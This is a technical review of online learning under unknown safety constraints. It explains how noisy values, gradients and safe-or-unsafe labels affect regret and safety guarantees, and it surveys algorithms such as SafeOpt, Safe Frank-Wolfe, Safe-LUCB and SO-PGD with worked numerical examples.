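# What a learner observes about an unknown safety constraint: noisy values, gradients and safe-or-unsafe signals

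## The problem and the signals a learner may receive

In online learning under an unknown safety constraint, a problem in optimisation theory and machine learning, a learner chooses an action in each of many rounds and incurs a loss for it. Every action must respect a limit whose exact form the learner does not know. For example, a grid operator managing electricity demand must keep line flows and voltages within bounds that depend on uncertain line parameters, and a doctor adjusting a dose must keep toxicity below a threshold for a patient whose response is still unclear. Both find out where the limit lies mainly by acting, and they must avoid overstepping it as they learn.

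After each action, a learner may observe the constraint's value (often with noise), its gradient, or only whether the action was safe. How well the learner can do depends partly on which of these it observes, and also on other assumptions, such as whether the constraint is linear or stays the same from round to round. Published results often differ in several of these ways at once, so a better bound in one paper may not be due to a better signal.

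### The protocol and its terms

The game lasts T rounds. The learner starts with a known set of actions, typically a region of d-dimensional space. An action x is safe when g(x) ≤ 0, where g is a constraint function that the learner does not know. Usually the learner does know a family of functions that contains g, such as all linear functions with bounded coefficients. Each round t runs as follows.

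1. The learner plays an action x_t from the known set.
2. The environment, possibly an adversary that has watched the earlier rounds, fixes a loss function f_t.
3. The learner pays f_t(x_t) and observes something about the loss. Some papers reveal the whole function, others its gradient or a single number.
4. The learner receives a signal about g.

Sridharan and Yoo (2025), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, define the signal in the fourth step as a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the constraint value at the played action. This general definition allows the signal to be either a noisy measurement of that value or a random binary outcome.

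Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed safe action in hindsight:

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min Σ f_t(x), with the minimum over all x such that g(x) ≤ 0.

A regret bound of order √T means that the average excess loss per round goes to zero as T grows. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not go to zero. Regret is measured against the best action under the true g, so it reflects the learner's ignorance of both the constraint and the losses.

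Per-round safety requires every action played to be safe. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, state the usual form of this requirement, which is that x_1, …, x_T are all safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability covers the whole run. A separate 99 percent guarantee for each round would be far weaker, since it would allow an average of about 100 unsafe actions over 10,000 rounds.

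This demand already applies in round one, before any signal has arrived, so the learner needs a known safe action to start from. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that, in practice, the cautious setting operators already use can usually serve as this action. They also assume that the learner knows the constraint's value there, and therefore the slack, which is how far that value lies below zero. With more slack, the learner can move further from its starting point without risk.

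In a one-dimensional example, the actions x are the numbers from 0 to 1, the loss is −x in every round, and the constraint is ax − 1 ≤ 0. The learner knows only that a lies between 1 and 4. The true value of a is 2, so the safe actions run from 0 to 0.5 and the best one is 0.5. The learner also knows the loss, so all its regret comes from not knowing a.

The learner can work out a safe action from the bound on a without being given one, since any action up to 0.25 would be safe even if a were 4. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) obtains its starting set the same way, by keeping the actions that are safe under every parameter within a known bound. The slack at 0.25 is actually 0.5, but the learner cannot assume any slack beforehand, because there would be none if a were 4.

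Three sets describe what the learner knows. The version space is the set of candidate constraint functions consistent with the observations so far, here the interval [1, 4] of values for a. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every candidate, here [0, 0.25]. The optimistic set contains the actions that are safe under at least one candidate, here all of [0, 1], because a might be 1. If the true function is in the version space, the true safe set contains the pessimistic set and lies within the optimistic set. A cautious learner chooses only actions in the pessimistic set, so its regret can fall only as that set grows towards the best safe action.

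### The signals, from richest to poorest

The most informative signal is the whole constraint function, revealed after the round. Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues use this protocol in *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*. In the example, the learner plays 0.25 once, sees the function 2x − 1, and plays 0.5 from then on, for a total regret of 0.25.

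The signal is usually weaker than this suggests. Sarkar and colleagues let the constraint change from round to round, so the revealed function describes a round that is already over. If the environment picked a new a between 1 and 4 every round, a learner who knew all past values still could not certify any action above 0.25 for the next round. Work in this setting therefore tends to bound the accumulated violation, in one of several senses, instead of promising that every action is safe.

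In the next case, the learner receives the exact value and gradient of g, but only at the action it played. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh) studies this case with a fixed constraint. In the example, the value at x = 0.25 is −0.5, so 0.25a − 1 = −0.5 and a = 2. The gradient is a itself. Either number alone determines a after one round, because a is the only unknown. A curved constraint is harder to learn because the value and gradient at one point describe g well only near that point. The learner needs a bound on the curvature to infer anything about actions further away.

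A learner without gradients can estimate them from several exact values per round. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) let the learner play d + 1 actions in each round, one at the current point and one a small distance δ away along each of the d coordinates. The differences between the values approximate the gradient. The error is at most ½√d·L·δ, where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes, so the learner can make the error arbitrarily small by shrinking δ. In the example, the learner might play 0.24 and 0.25, observe −0.52 and −0.50, and compute a slope of 0.02/0.01 = 2.

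This depends heavily on exact readings. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each reading, the same calculation would give a slope with a standard deviation of about 14, making the estimate useless for a number known to lie between 1 and 4. The learner plays all d + 1 actions, so all of them must be safe, and the starting point must have positive slack. With exact gradients, Hutchinson and Alizadeh need only a safe starting point, which may be on the boundary.

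In much of the literature, the learner receives one noisy value per round. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024), for instance, gives the learner the value of a linear constraint at the played action plus random error with mean zero. Suppose that in the example the error has standard deviation 0.1 and the learner stays at x = 0.25. Dividing a reading by 0.25 to estimate a raises the standard deviation to 0.4. Averaging 100 readings reduces it to 0.04, so two standard deviations leave a uncertain by about 0.08 either way. If the estimate is 2, the plausible values of a run from 1.92 to 2.08. The pessimistic set then reaches 1/2.08, or about 0.48, and the optimistic set reaches 1/1.92, or about 0.52.

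Those hundred rounds add 25 to the regret, and each later round at 0.48 adds about 0.02. The learner can do better by moving up as soon as its estimate allows. At 0.48 the same noise causes only about half as much error in the estimate of a, so larger actions add less regret and give more information. The remaining gap shrinks roughly like 1/√t, and summing 1/√t over T rounds gives regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Two standard deviations are enough for a single check at about 95 percent confidence, but a guarantee over the whole run needs wider intervals, which confidence sets from regression provide. This result is partly due to the example having one dimension, where every action except 0 gives information about the only unknown. In several dimensions, a reading gives information about the constraint along the direction played, and the best direction for the loss may not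 be the one that most needs exploring.

The safety label is a single bit, "safe" or "unsafe". An exact label at x = 0.25 or any smaller action is "safe" for every a between 1 and 4, so the version space never shrinks. The pessimistic set stays at [0, 0.25], and the learner loses 0.25 in every round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. A "safe" label at x = 0.3 would rule out every a above 3.33, but that action would violate the constraint if a were 4, so a learner that must be safe in every round cannot try it.

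Safe-or-unsafe labels can be less informative than noisy values of the safety function, even when the data include unsafe points. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates this with a safety function that is linear in a one-dimensional state. A learner that sees noisy values can fit a line and extrapolate, so it remains uncertain only near the boundary. If it sees only labels, even perfectly accurate ones, it remains uncertain about every state between the cluster of safe points and the cluster of unsafe points.

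In the last case on the list, the learner receives no separate signal about the constraint. Chaudhary and Kalathil note that learning is then impossible if nothing else carries information about it. In the example, the loss −x does not depend on a, so the learner stays at 0.25. Learning is possible in Amani and colleagues' setting because the loss and the constraint share an unknown parameter, which the learner can infer from noisy losses without seeing the constraint value. If the loss in the example were −ax, observed with noise of standard deviation 0.1, each loss would carry exactly as much information about a as a noisy constraint value, and the figure of 0.48 after 100 rounds would be the same. By contrast, *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) gives the constraint its own parameter, unrelated to the reward, so the learner needs separate noisy measurements of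 the constraint.

A richer constraint signal does not always allow lower regret. In the example, a learner with no constraint signal but an informative loss achieves lower regret than one with an error-free safe-or-unsafe label and an uninformative loss.

### What is measured, how noisily, and where

Terms such as "zeroth-order feedback" (function values) and "binary feedback" (safe-or-unsafe labels) describe what the learner measures, but not whether the measurements are noisy or whether the learner may query actions it does not play. These three properties vary independently, and results that look contradictory often differ in one that the term does not cover.

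The gradients a learner observes may be noisy. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses one method both with noisy gradients and with only noisy values, from which the method estimates gradients by finite differences. Comparing an exact-gradient algorithm with a noisy-value algorithm does not isolate the effect of observing gradients, because the two algorithms also differ in whether their observations are noisy.

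Noise can make a safe-or-unsafe label more informative. Suppose the random label that Sridharan and Yoo allow reads "unsafe" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), a logistic curve in the constraint value g. At x = 0.25, where g is −0.5, about 38 percent of the labels are "unsafe" although the action is safe. A single label is unreliable, but the long-run frequency of "unsafe" labels reveals g and therefore a. Matching the precision of 100 noisy values takes roughly 40,000 such labels. Exact labels at the same action would never reach that precision, because they discard the distance to the boundary, which the random label preserves in its odds.

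Being able to query actions without playing them can matter more than either of the other properties. Suppose the learner in the example can request an exact safe-or-unsafe label for any action. It can then locate the boundary to within 0.006 in seven queries by repeatedly halving the interval from 0.25 to 1. This makes the label nearly as good as an exact value, although it was worthless when available only at played actions.

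Many algorithms access the constraint through an oracle. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) describes two common types. A membership oracle reports whether a chosen point is feasible. A separation oracle takes an infeasible point and returns a hyperplane with that point on one side and the whole feasible set on the other. Existing methods query these oracles at arbitrary points several times per round, with on the order of d log T calls for membership and log T for some separation-based methods. The exact constraint value and gradient at the played action are enough to answer both kinds of query, but only at that action. The paper's algorithm uses one such value and gradient per round.

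Bennett and colleagues study a learner that acts in episodes, like a cleaning robot that makes one tour of a house at a time. Between episodes, it may ask a person to label actions it did not take, but only in states it has already visited. The robot can thus learn that driving forward at the top of the stairs is unsafe without falling down them. These exact labels, together with a policy known to be safe, allow the method to learn without ever taking an unsafe action.

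Where no such access exists, probing is dangerous, and the statement of a safety guarantee must make clear whether it covers the probes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies the training of a model on human judgements. It requires the constraints to hold for every policy that the algorithm runs to collect data, including auxiliary policies used only to estimate a gradient. A guarantee for the main sequence of policies alone would permit unsafe behaviour during the estimation steps. Here too, the algorithm starts from a known safe point, such as a fine-tuned reference model that meets every threshold with some margin.

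### When the constant term is unknown too

The learner in the example knew the constraint's limit, the constant 1 in ax − 1. In the linear models of Chaudhary and Kalathil and of Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, the learner also knows the limit but not the coefficients.

Suppose b is also unknown in the constraint ax − b ≤ 0, and the learner knows only that x = 0.25 is safe. An exact gradient still gives a = 2, but any b of at least 0.5 fits the evidence. The boundary, b/a, could therefore be at 0.25 or anywhere above it. Measuring the gradient at other points does not help, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere.

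One exact value without a gradient is more informative. At x = 0.25 it shows a slack of 0.5, and since the slope is at most 4, the learner can safely move a further 0.5/4 = 0.125, to 0.375. A value and a gradient together give b = 1 and place the boundary at 0.5. Two exact values at different safe actions, say −1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 0.25, do the same, so several readings per round are useful even when the constraint is a straight line.

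Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, compares the constraints ρ(x − 1) ≤ 0 and ρx ≤ 0 for some small positive ρ, with actions in [0, 1] and loss −x. The constraints have the same gradient, but the best safe action is 1 under the first and 0 under the second. By contrast, Aggarwal observes that adding a constant to a loss changes the learner's total and the comparator's total equally, so regret doesn't change. Gradients can therefore provide all the information about the loss that a learner needs to minimise regret, but they don't determine where the constraint boundary lies.

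### The mean value and the noisy reading

In most of this work the constraint binds the mean value g(x), not the noisy number that the learner reads. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, for instance, require the noiseless linear value to stay within the limit in every round, either with high probability or in expectation. (The version in expectation is weaker. The learner's action depends on past noise, and an unlucky run may break the limit if other runs stay far enough below it.)

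A reading above zero therefore does not prove a violation. In the example, the true value at x = 0.48 is −0.04, which is safe, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1, about a third of the readings are positive. A learner that treated every positive reading as a violation would abandon a safe action.

Random variation in the cost can itself be dangerous. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, consider drug doses, where a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its spread. A patient suffers the toxicity that actually occurs, so a bound on the average may be too weak. They therefore require the realised cost of each decision to stay below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. To ensure this, they add a margin of κ√(2 log(1/δ)) to the mean, where κ measures the size of the noise, and then scale the sum by the effect of the dose.

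The margin can be large. If the constant noise of 0.1 in the running example belongs to the cost itself, and a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit is allowed, the same bound gives a margin of about 0.245. The largest permitted action then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, even for a learner who knows a exactly. The comparison action used to calculate regret falls too, so regret under a realised-cost constraint and regret under a mean constraint are measured against different benchmarks.

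Readings alone may not show which of the two problems the learner faces. Two versions of the example, adapted from a construction of Aggarwal's, give the learner the same numbers. In the first, the constraint is always 2x − 1 and each reading is off by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. In the second, the readings are exact, but the constraint itself shifts by +0.1 or −0.1 in each round. The action 0.5 is always safe in the first version but unsafe in half the rounds of the second, where only actions up to 0.45 are always safe. More data cannot help the learner tell the versions apart unless it knows something about the noise. Aggarwal proves that even with a known Gaussian noise distribution, the learner can distinguish such cases only slowly.

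## Noisy values from the first safe methods to the T^(2/3) bound, 2015 to 2022

When the constraint is fixed and only the readings are noisy, a learner can estimate the constraint value at a safe action by playing it repeatedly and averaging the readings. Before playing a new action, the learner must know that it is safe, which requires an assumption linking the value at one action to the values at others. Most methods of this period assumed either that nearby actions have similar values or that the constraint is linear.

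### Growing a safe set with Gaussian processes

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, took the first route with SafeOpt. This algorithm picks from a finite set of actions, such as electrode settings for spinal cord therapy, where a bad setting can be painful. Each action x has an unknown reward f(x). The learner observes f(x) plus noise when it plays x, and every action it plays must have a reward of at least h. The same function f determines both reward and safety, so g = h − f in the notation used so far.

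SafeOpt computes its confidence intervals from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose kernel sets how strongly the values at two actions correlate. After some readings, the Gaussian process gives every action a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near actions the learner has tried. SafeOpt forms the interval μ(x) ± √β·σ(x) and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same action, so the interval never widens. The lower end of the resulting interval is the lower confidence bound ℓ(x).

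A new action x′ joins the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two actions and L is a known limit on how fast the reward can change with distance. In other words, x′ is safe even if the reward at x is as low as the data allow and then falls as steeply as possible on the way to x′.

In the running example, the safety function is 1 − ax, the threshold h is 0, and L, the steepest slope the learner considers possible, is 4. For simplicity, the learner here uses plain averages instead of a Gaussian process. If it takes 16 readings at x = 0.25, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and they average 0.5, then subtracting two standard deviations of the average, or 0.05, gives a lower bound of 0.45. The learner can therefore certify every action up to 0.25 + 0.45/4, or about 0.36. Measuring there lets it certify actions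 up to about 0.42. If the lower bound is always 0.05 below the true value, the steps keep halving and the safe set never grows past 0.475, although every action up to 0.5 is safe.

Sui and colleagues build this stall into their benchmark. They compare SafeOpt with the best action that a learner could certify if it knew f only to within ε, which may be much worse than the best safe action. If the safe actions form two separate regions with dangerous ones in between, a learner that starts in the wrong region may never cross, however many readings it takes. (Linear constraints avoid this, since the actions that satisfy them form a single convex region, provided the known action set is convex too.)

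Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers actions that might be the best and "expanders", which might certify new actions as safe if their true reward turned out to be high. It plays whichever of these has the widest interval. In simulations on a 50 × 50 grid, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always played the certified action with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule was just as cautious but sometimes got stuck, because it skipped unpromising actions near the edge of the safe set that would have allowed it to certify better ones.

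The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every action played is safe, and after t* rounds the algorithm can name an action within ε of the benchmark. Here t* is the smallest number of rounds for which

t*/(β·γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the size of the largest reachable safe set, γ measures how much t* readings can reveal about the function, and C depends only on the noise. This is a bound on search time. It puts no limit on the loss accumulated along the way, and as Amani and colleagues point out, a regret bound would imply convergence but convergence does not imply a regret bound.

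The proof also uses a very large β, equal to 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ), where B bounds the complexity of f. Even with γ = 1, t = 100 and δ = 0.1, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations in each direction. Shrinking it to the width of a two-standard-deviation interval would take more than 20,000 times as many readings.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) used a later and much tighter result in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, StageOpt, multiplies the standard deviation by B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))), where σ is now the noise level. For the same γ and δ, this multiplier is B plus about 2.9σ.

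StageOpt also separates safety from reward, which brings it closer to the problem in this report. It maximises a utility subject to one or more unrelated safety functions, each with its own noisy readings and threshold. It certifies new actions by SafeOpt's rule, but plays only expanders for the first T₀ rounds and then searches the certified set for the highest utility.

In a clinical experiment, the researchers used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient over 564 trials in ten weeks. It tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials it clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient, and the safety guarantee depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check on a patient. In an earlier test on real film ratings, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

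L may also be hard to estimate in practice. Both papers describe a variant that doesn't use L and certifies an action as safe when its own lower confidence bound clears the threshold. The drawback for SafeOpt is that the total number of actions replaces N + 1 in the theorem.

### From smooth functions to linear constraints

These methods scale poorly with dimension. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, object that SafeOpt needs a grid over the action space, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d. Ten grid points per dimension give a million actions in six dimensions. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings.

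Usmanova and colleagues instead assume that the constraints are linear, so a reading at one action also gives information about distant actions. The 16 readings at x = 0.25 place the coefficient a within 0.2 of 2. A learner that knows the constraint is linear can therefore certify every action up to 1/2.2, or about 0.45, whereas the smoothness rule stopped at 0.36 with the same readings.

In d dimensions a linear constraint reads aᵀx ≤ b, with an unknown coefficient vector a. Take b as known for now. After n readings y_t = aᵀx_t + noise, the learner computes the regularised least-squares estimate

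â = V⁻¹ Σ y_t x_t, where V = λI + Σ x_t x_tᵀ.

The matrix V records how much the learner has explored in each direction, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps V invertible. The confidence set is the ellipsoid of all vectors a with

(a − â)ᵀ V (a − â) ≤ β².

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many readings and long in directions with few. Chaudhary and Kalathil take its radius from the literature on linear bandits. For one constraint, the radius is β = R√(d·log((1 + nM²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S, where R is the noise level and M and S bound the lengths of the actions and of a, respectively. With this radius, the ellipsoid contains the true a with probability at least 1 − δ, so it can serve as the version space.

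For any action x, the largest value of aᵀx over the ellipsoid is âᵀx + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x). The pessimistic set is therefore

{x : âᵀx + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ b}.

The square-root term is a safety margin, and it is larger in directions the learner has rarely tried. The inequality guarantees safety if the true a is in the ellipsoid, because the true constraint value at x is then at most the left-hand side, which is at most b.

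Suppose, for example, that the problem has two dimensions, b = 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The learner has played (0.25, 0) a hundred times and (0, 0.25) four times, and its estimate is â = (2, 2). Suppose also that λ is negligible and β is 0.2, two standard deviations of the noise. The margin is then 0.032 at (0.4, 0) and 0.16, five times as much, at (0, 0.4). The pessimistic set extends to 0.48 along the first axis but only to 0.42 along the second, although the estimated constraint is the same along both.

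### Safe Frank-Wolfe and its successor

Usmanova and colleagues used such estimates to minimise a fixed convex loss when both the coefficients and the limits of the constraints are unknown. To learn the limits, they added a constant entry of −1 to every action in the regression, which then estimated d + 1 numbers per constraint.

Their algorithm, Safe Frank-Wolfe, adapts a classical optimisation method that takes small steps towards promising corners of the feasible set. Each step t goes as follows.

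1. The learner measures the constraints at 2d points around its current position, a small distance away in both directions along each coordinate, and repeats each measurement several times.
2. It updates the least-squares estimate of the feasible set, using all readings so far.
3. It finds the point of the estimated set that the current loss gradient favours most.
4. It moves a fraction 1/(t + 2) of the way towards that point.

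The target in the third step comes from the plain estimate rather than the pessimistic set, so it may be unsafe. The method stays safe because its steps are short. If the estimated boundaries were fixed, moving a fraction 1/(t + 2) of the way towards a point on a boundary would reduce the remaining distance by at most that fraction, so at least about 1/t of the original slack would be left after t steps. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√n with n readings. The slack therefore stays larger than the error as long as n grows like t², with extra logarithmic factors because the estimated boundaries do move.

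The step count and the reading count together give the sample complexity, the number of readings needed for an accuracy of ε. With exact loss gradients, the method needs about 1/ε steps, so it needs about 1/ε² constraint readings. Usmanova and colleagues prove a bound of order d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension.

The main guarantee covers the positions x_t, but the probes around them may lie slightly outside the feasible set, so the method does not guarantee safety in every round. Where that is unacceptable, the paper proposes tightening every constraint enough to keep the probes inside.

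Fereydounian, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, also allow probes slightly outside the safe set. Their method, Reliable Frank-Wolfe, uses the same probing scheme and least-squares estimate but improves the analysis. It handles noisy loss gradients by combining each new gradient with earlier ones, and it also finds an approximately stationary point when the loss is non-convex. For convex losses, the paper gives the following comparison, up to logarithmic factors.

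| Method | Loss gradients | Loss-gradient queries | Constraint readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Frank-Wolfe | exact | 1/ε | d³/ε² |
| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | exact | 1/ε | d²/ε² |
| Safe Frank-Wolfe | noisy | 1/ε³ | d³/ε² |
| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | noisy | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ |

With exact gradients, the newer method is better by a factor of d. With noisy gradients, it uses fewer loss queries but more constraint readings. At d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, loss queries fall from a million to ten thousand, while constraint readings rise from ten million to ten billion. The readings probably rise because the method draws about one noisy gradient per step and so takes about 1/ε² steps. If readings must grow with the square of the number of steps, as in Safe Frank-Wolfe, they grow as 1/ε⁴. The constraint signal is the same in all four rows, so a difference in the *loss* signal alone can change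 how many constraint readings a method uses.

Later papers do not always quote these figures consistently. *Log Barriers* lists Safe Frank-Wolfe at d³/ε³ and Reliable Frank-Wolfe at d²/ε⁴. The d³/ε³ figure is higher than the original paper's count of constraint readings. It may be a single rate meant to cover both constraint readings and loss-gradient queries, since the loss needs 1/ε³ queries when its gradients are noisy.

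In a small experiment, Usmanova and colleagues also compared Safe Frank-Wolfe with a method that takes all its readings in a region known to be safe, fixes the pessimistic set once, and only then optimises. Both used 5,500 readings and 15 optimisation steps. Safe Frank-Wolfe came closer to the optimum because it took readings as it moved, which made them more informative. The other method could at best reach the optimum of the set it had fixed in advance.

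### Learning the constraint through the loss

In the setting of Amani and colleagues, the learner observes only its loss, μᵀx + noise, and must satisfy μᵀBx ≤ c, where B and c are known. The loss and the constraint share the unknown μ, so a confidence ellipsoid for μ built from the losses also gives a range of possible values for μᵀBx.

Safe-LUCB has two phases. For the first T′ rounds, it plays random actions from a set that is safe for every μ within the known bound. In every later round, it recomputes the ellipsoid and the pessimistic set from all losses so far. It then optimistically picks the action in the pessimistic set and the μ in the ellipsoid that together give the lowest predicted loss.

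Optimism, the standard approach for linear bandits, normally works because the best action is always available, so the lowest predicted loss is never above the true best loss. Here the best safe action x* may lie outside the pessimistic set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety", and most of their analysis is about bounding it.

Its size depends on the safety gap Δ = c − μᵀBx*, the distance from the limit at the best action. (The slack is measured at the known safe action instead.) If Δ is positive and the learner knows it, an exploration phase of length proportional to β²/Δ² is enough to bring x* into the pessimistic set permanently. That length grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm then behaves like an ordinary linear bandit method, and the total regret is of order √T·log T.

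In the running example, let the loss be −ax and suppose a separate, known constraint limits the learner to actions no greater than 0.4. The best action is then 0.4, with a gap of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The learner only has to establish that a is at most 2.5 and doesn't need to locate the true boundary at 0.5. About ten noisy losses at x = 0.25 are enough for a single check at two standard deviations.

The positive gap is a strong assumption. It means the constraint does not bind at the best action, and in a linear problem such a constraint could be removed without changing the best action. The √T bound therefore applies when the safety constraint does not affect which action is best, and the constraint adds regret only while the learner is finding this out.

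*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) reaches the same order of expected regret, √T·log T, in a related setting where the expected reward itself must stay above a threshold. The action with the highest expected reward therefore also satisfies the constraint by the largest margin.

When Δ is zero, the best action lies on the unknown boundary, and no finite number of noisy readings can certify it exactly. Amani and colleagues prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3)·log T for this case, with an exploration phase of about T^(2/3) rounds. The same bound applies if the learner doesn't know the gap Δ. They also propose a variant that estimates a lower bound on Δ during exploration and stops exploring early if this lower bound becomes positive. The variant did better in their simulations, but they don't analyze its regret separately.

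It is less clear whether Safe-LUCB's regret can actually grow as T^(2/3) or the proof is just loose. The algorithm keeps updating its ellipsoid in the second phase, but the proof uses only the accuracy reached by the end of exploration, because the later actions depend on each other in ways that are hard to analyse. On the other hand, skipping the exploration phase made the regret much worse in one simulated instance. Amani and colleagues left open whether the rate could be improved at zero gap.

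### SO-PGD: explore first, then descend

Chaudhary and Kalathil (AAAI 2022) made the loss harder by letting an adversary choose a new convex function every round. They also made the constraint signal more direct by giving the learner a noisy reading of each linear constraint at the action it plays. Assuming a positive safety gap would not be meaningful here, since the best action depends on losses the adversary has yet to choose.

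Their algorithm is Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent, or SO-PGD. For the first T₀ rounds it plays

x_t = (1 − γ)x_s + γζ_t,

where x_s is the known safe action and ζ_t is a random vector of length at most 1 that varies in all directions. The mixing weight γ is the slack at x_s divided by a bound on the length of the constraint coefficients. With that choice even the worst random vector cannot push the action past the limit. The randomness is there because x_s alone would reveal only one combination of the coefficients.

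After T₀ rounds the learner computes the least-squares estimate, the ellipsoid and the pessimistic set once. For the remaining rounds it runs ordinary projected gradient descent, stepping against the gradient of the latest loss and then, if the step leaves the pessimistic set, moving to the nearest point in the set. Every action is safe with high probability, in the first phase because of the choice of γ and in the second because the pessimistic set lies inside the true safe set.

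The regret splits into three parts.

- **Exploration.** For T₀ rounds the learner plays near x_s, whatever the losses are. Each of these rounds may cost a constant amount, so the total is of order T₀.
- **Gradient descent.** Measured against the best action in the pessimistic set, the standard analysis gives order √T.
- **The safety margin.** The best safe action may lie just outside the pessimistic set. After T₀ readings the distance is of order 1/√T₀, and the learner may pay for it in every remaining round, for a total of order T/√T₀.

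Chaudhary and Kalathil bound the distance in the last part using a lemma from Fereydounian and colleagues. The lemma shows that if every constraint of the true feasible set is tightened by τ, every safe action is within a constant times √d·τ of the shrunken set. With τ of order 1/√T₀, the shrunken set fits inside the pessimistic one.

A longer exploration phase raises the first regret term, T₀, and lowers the last, T/√T₀. The two are equal when T₀^(3/2) = T, which gives T₀ = T^(2/3). Both are then of order T^(2/3), which is more than the √T from gradient descent, so the total regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

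For T = 1,000,000 this gives T₀ = 10,000. The table below compares shorter and longer exploration phases. The last column applies the two-phase scheme to the running example, where each exploration round at x = 0.25 adds 0.25 to the regret and the later margin is about 0.2/√T₀ per round. This margin is again two standard deviations, assuming an estimate of 2.

| Exploration rounds T₀ | T/√T₀ | Sum | Regret in the running example |
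|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 | about 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 | about 6,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | about 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 | about 25,600 |

The sum in the third column is smallest at about 6,300 exploration rounds, where it is 18,900, rather than where the two terms are equal. Using the exact minimum changes only the constant, and the exponent stays at 2/3.

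However, the constants can matter a lot. A small slack forces a small γ, so the exploratory actions stay close to x_s and each reading gives less information about the coefficients. The theorem also requires T₀ to exceed a quantity that grows as the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack makes the shortest allowed exploration phase about sixteen times longer.

Chaudhary and Kalathil ran SO-PGD with these numbers, a million rounds and T₀ = 10,000, on a two-dimensional square. All the actions they plot are safe. Regret divided by t^(2/3) levelled off at about 20 for a linear loss and about 4 for a quadratic one, or total regrets of roughly 200,000 and 40,000. They read this as confirmation of the rate, but it is weak evidence for the exponent because SO-PGD stops updating the pessimistic set after round 10,000. From then on, any loss from the margin would eventually grow in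 proportion to t within a single run. A proper test would compare runs in which T and T₀ increase together.

### Why T^(2/3) is not the limit of the signal

Freezing the set also produces the T^(2/3) rate. In the run above, the learner receives another 990,000 constraint readings after the exploration phase and uses none of them. In the running example, these later readings would add less regret and be more precise than the early ones, because the learner would take them closer to the boundary.

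If the learner in the example kept updating its estimate instead, with the same signal and noise, its margin after t readings near the boundary would be about 0.1/√t. Summed over a million rounds, that is about 200, compared with 4,500 for the best row of the table. Both figures use intervals of two standard deviations, and the 200 excludes a small loss at the start.

The example has only one dimension, though. In several dimensions, the losses may not lead the learner where it most needs to explore, and a separate exploration phase is a crude way to handle this. Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether a √T bound is possible without further assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues later showed that it is, using an algorithm that learns the constraint while it minimises regret, under the same assumptions and with the same noisy readings. Noisy values therefore do not force the T^(2/3) rate,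 which Hutchinson and colleagues attribute to the pure-exploration phase of the earlier two-phase method.

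## Safe-or-unsafe labels, 2017 to 2026

Methods from the previous period relied on numerical readings of the constraint, but many learners are told only whether an action is safe. A person watching a robot, for example, can call an action unsafe but would struggle to give a number for how unsafe it is. How useful this one-bit signal is to a cautious learner depends heavily on how it arises.

An exact label is the sign of g at the played action. A noisy label is the sign after random error is added to g, as when an alarm sounds whenever a noisy sensor reads above the limit. A harm event is a random accident, such as a toxic reaction to a drug, whose probability the constraint limits. All three appear in the literature as "binary feedback", but only the exact label stops a safe learner from learning.

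### Exact labels at played actions

In the running example, the safe learner learned nothing from exact labels, and the same holds for any class of constraint functions. A learner that must be safe with certainty plays only actions that are safe under every candidate in the version space, so every candidate predicts the label "safe" and none is ruled out. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T unless the best safe action is already in the pessimistic set or the losses provide information about g.

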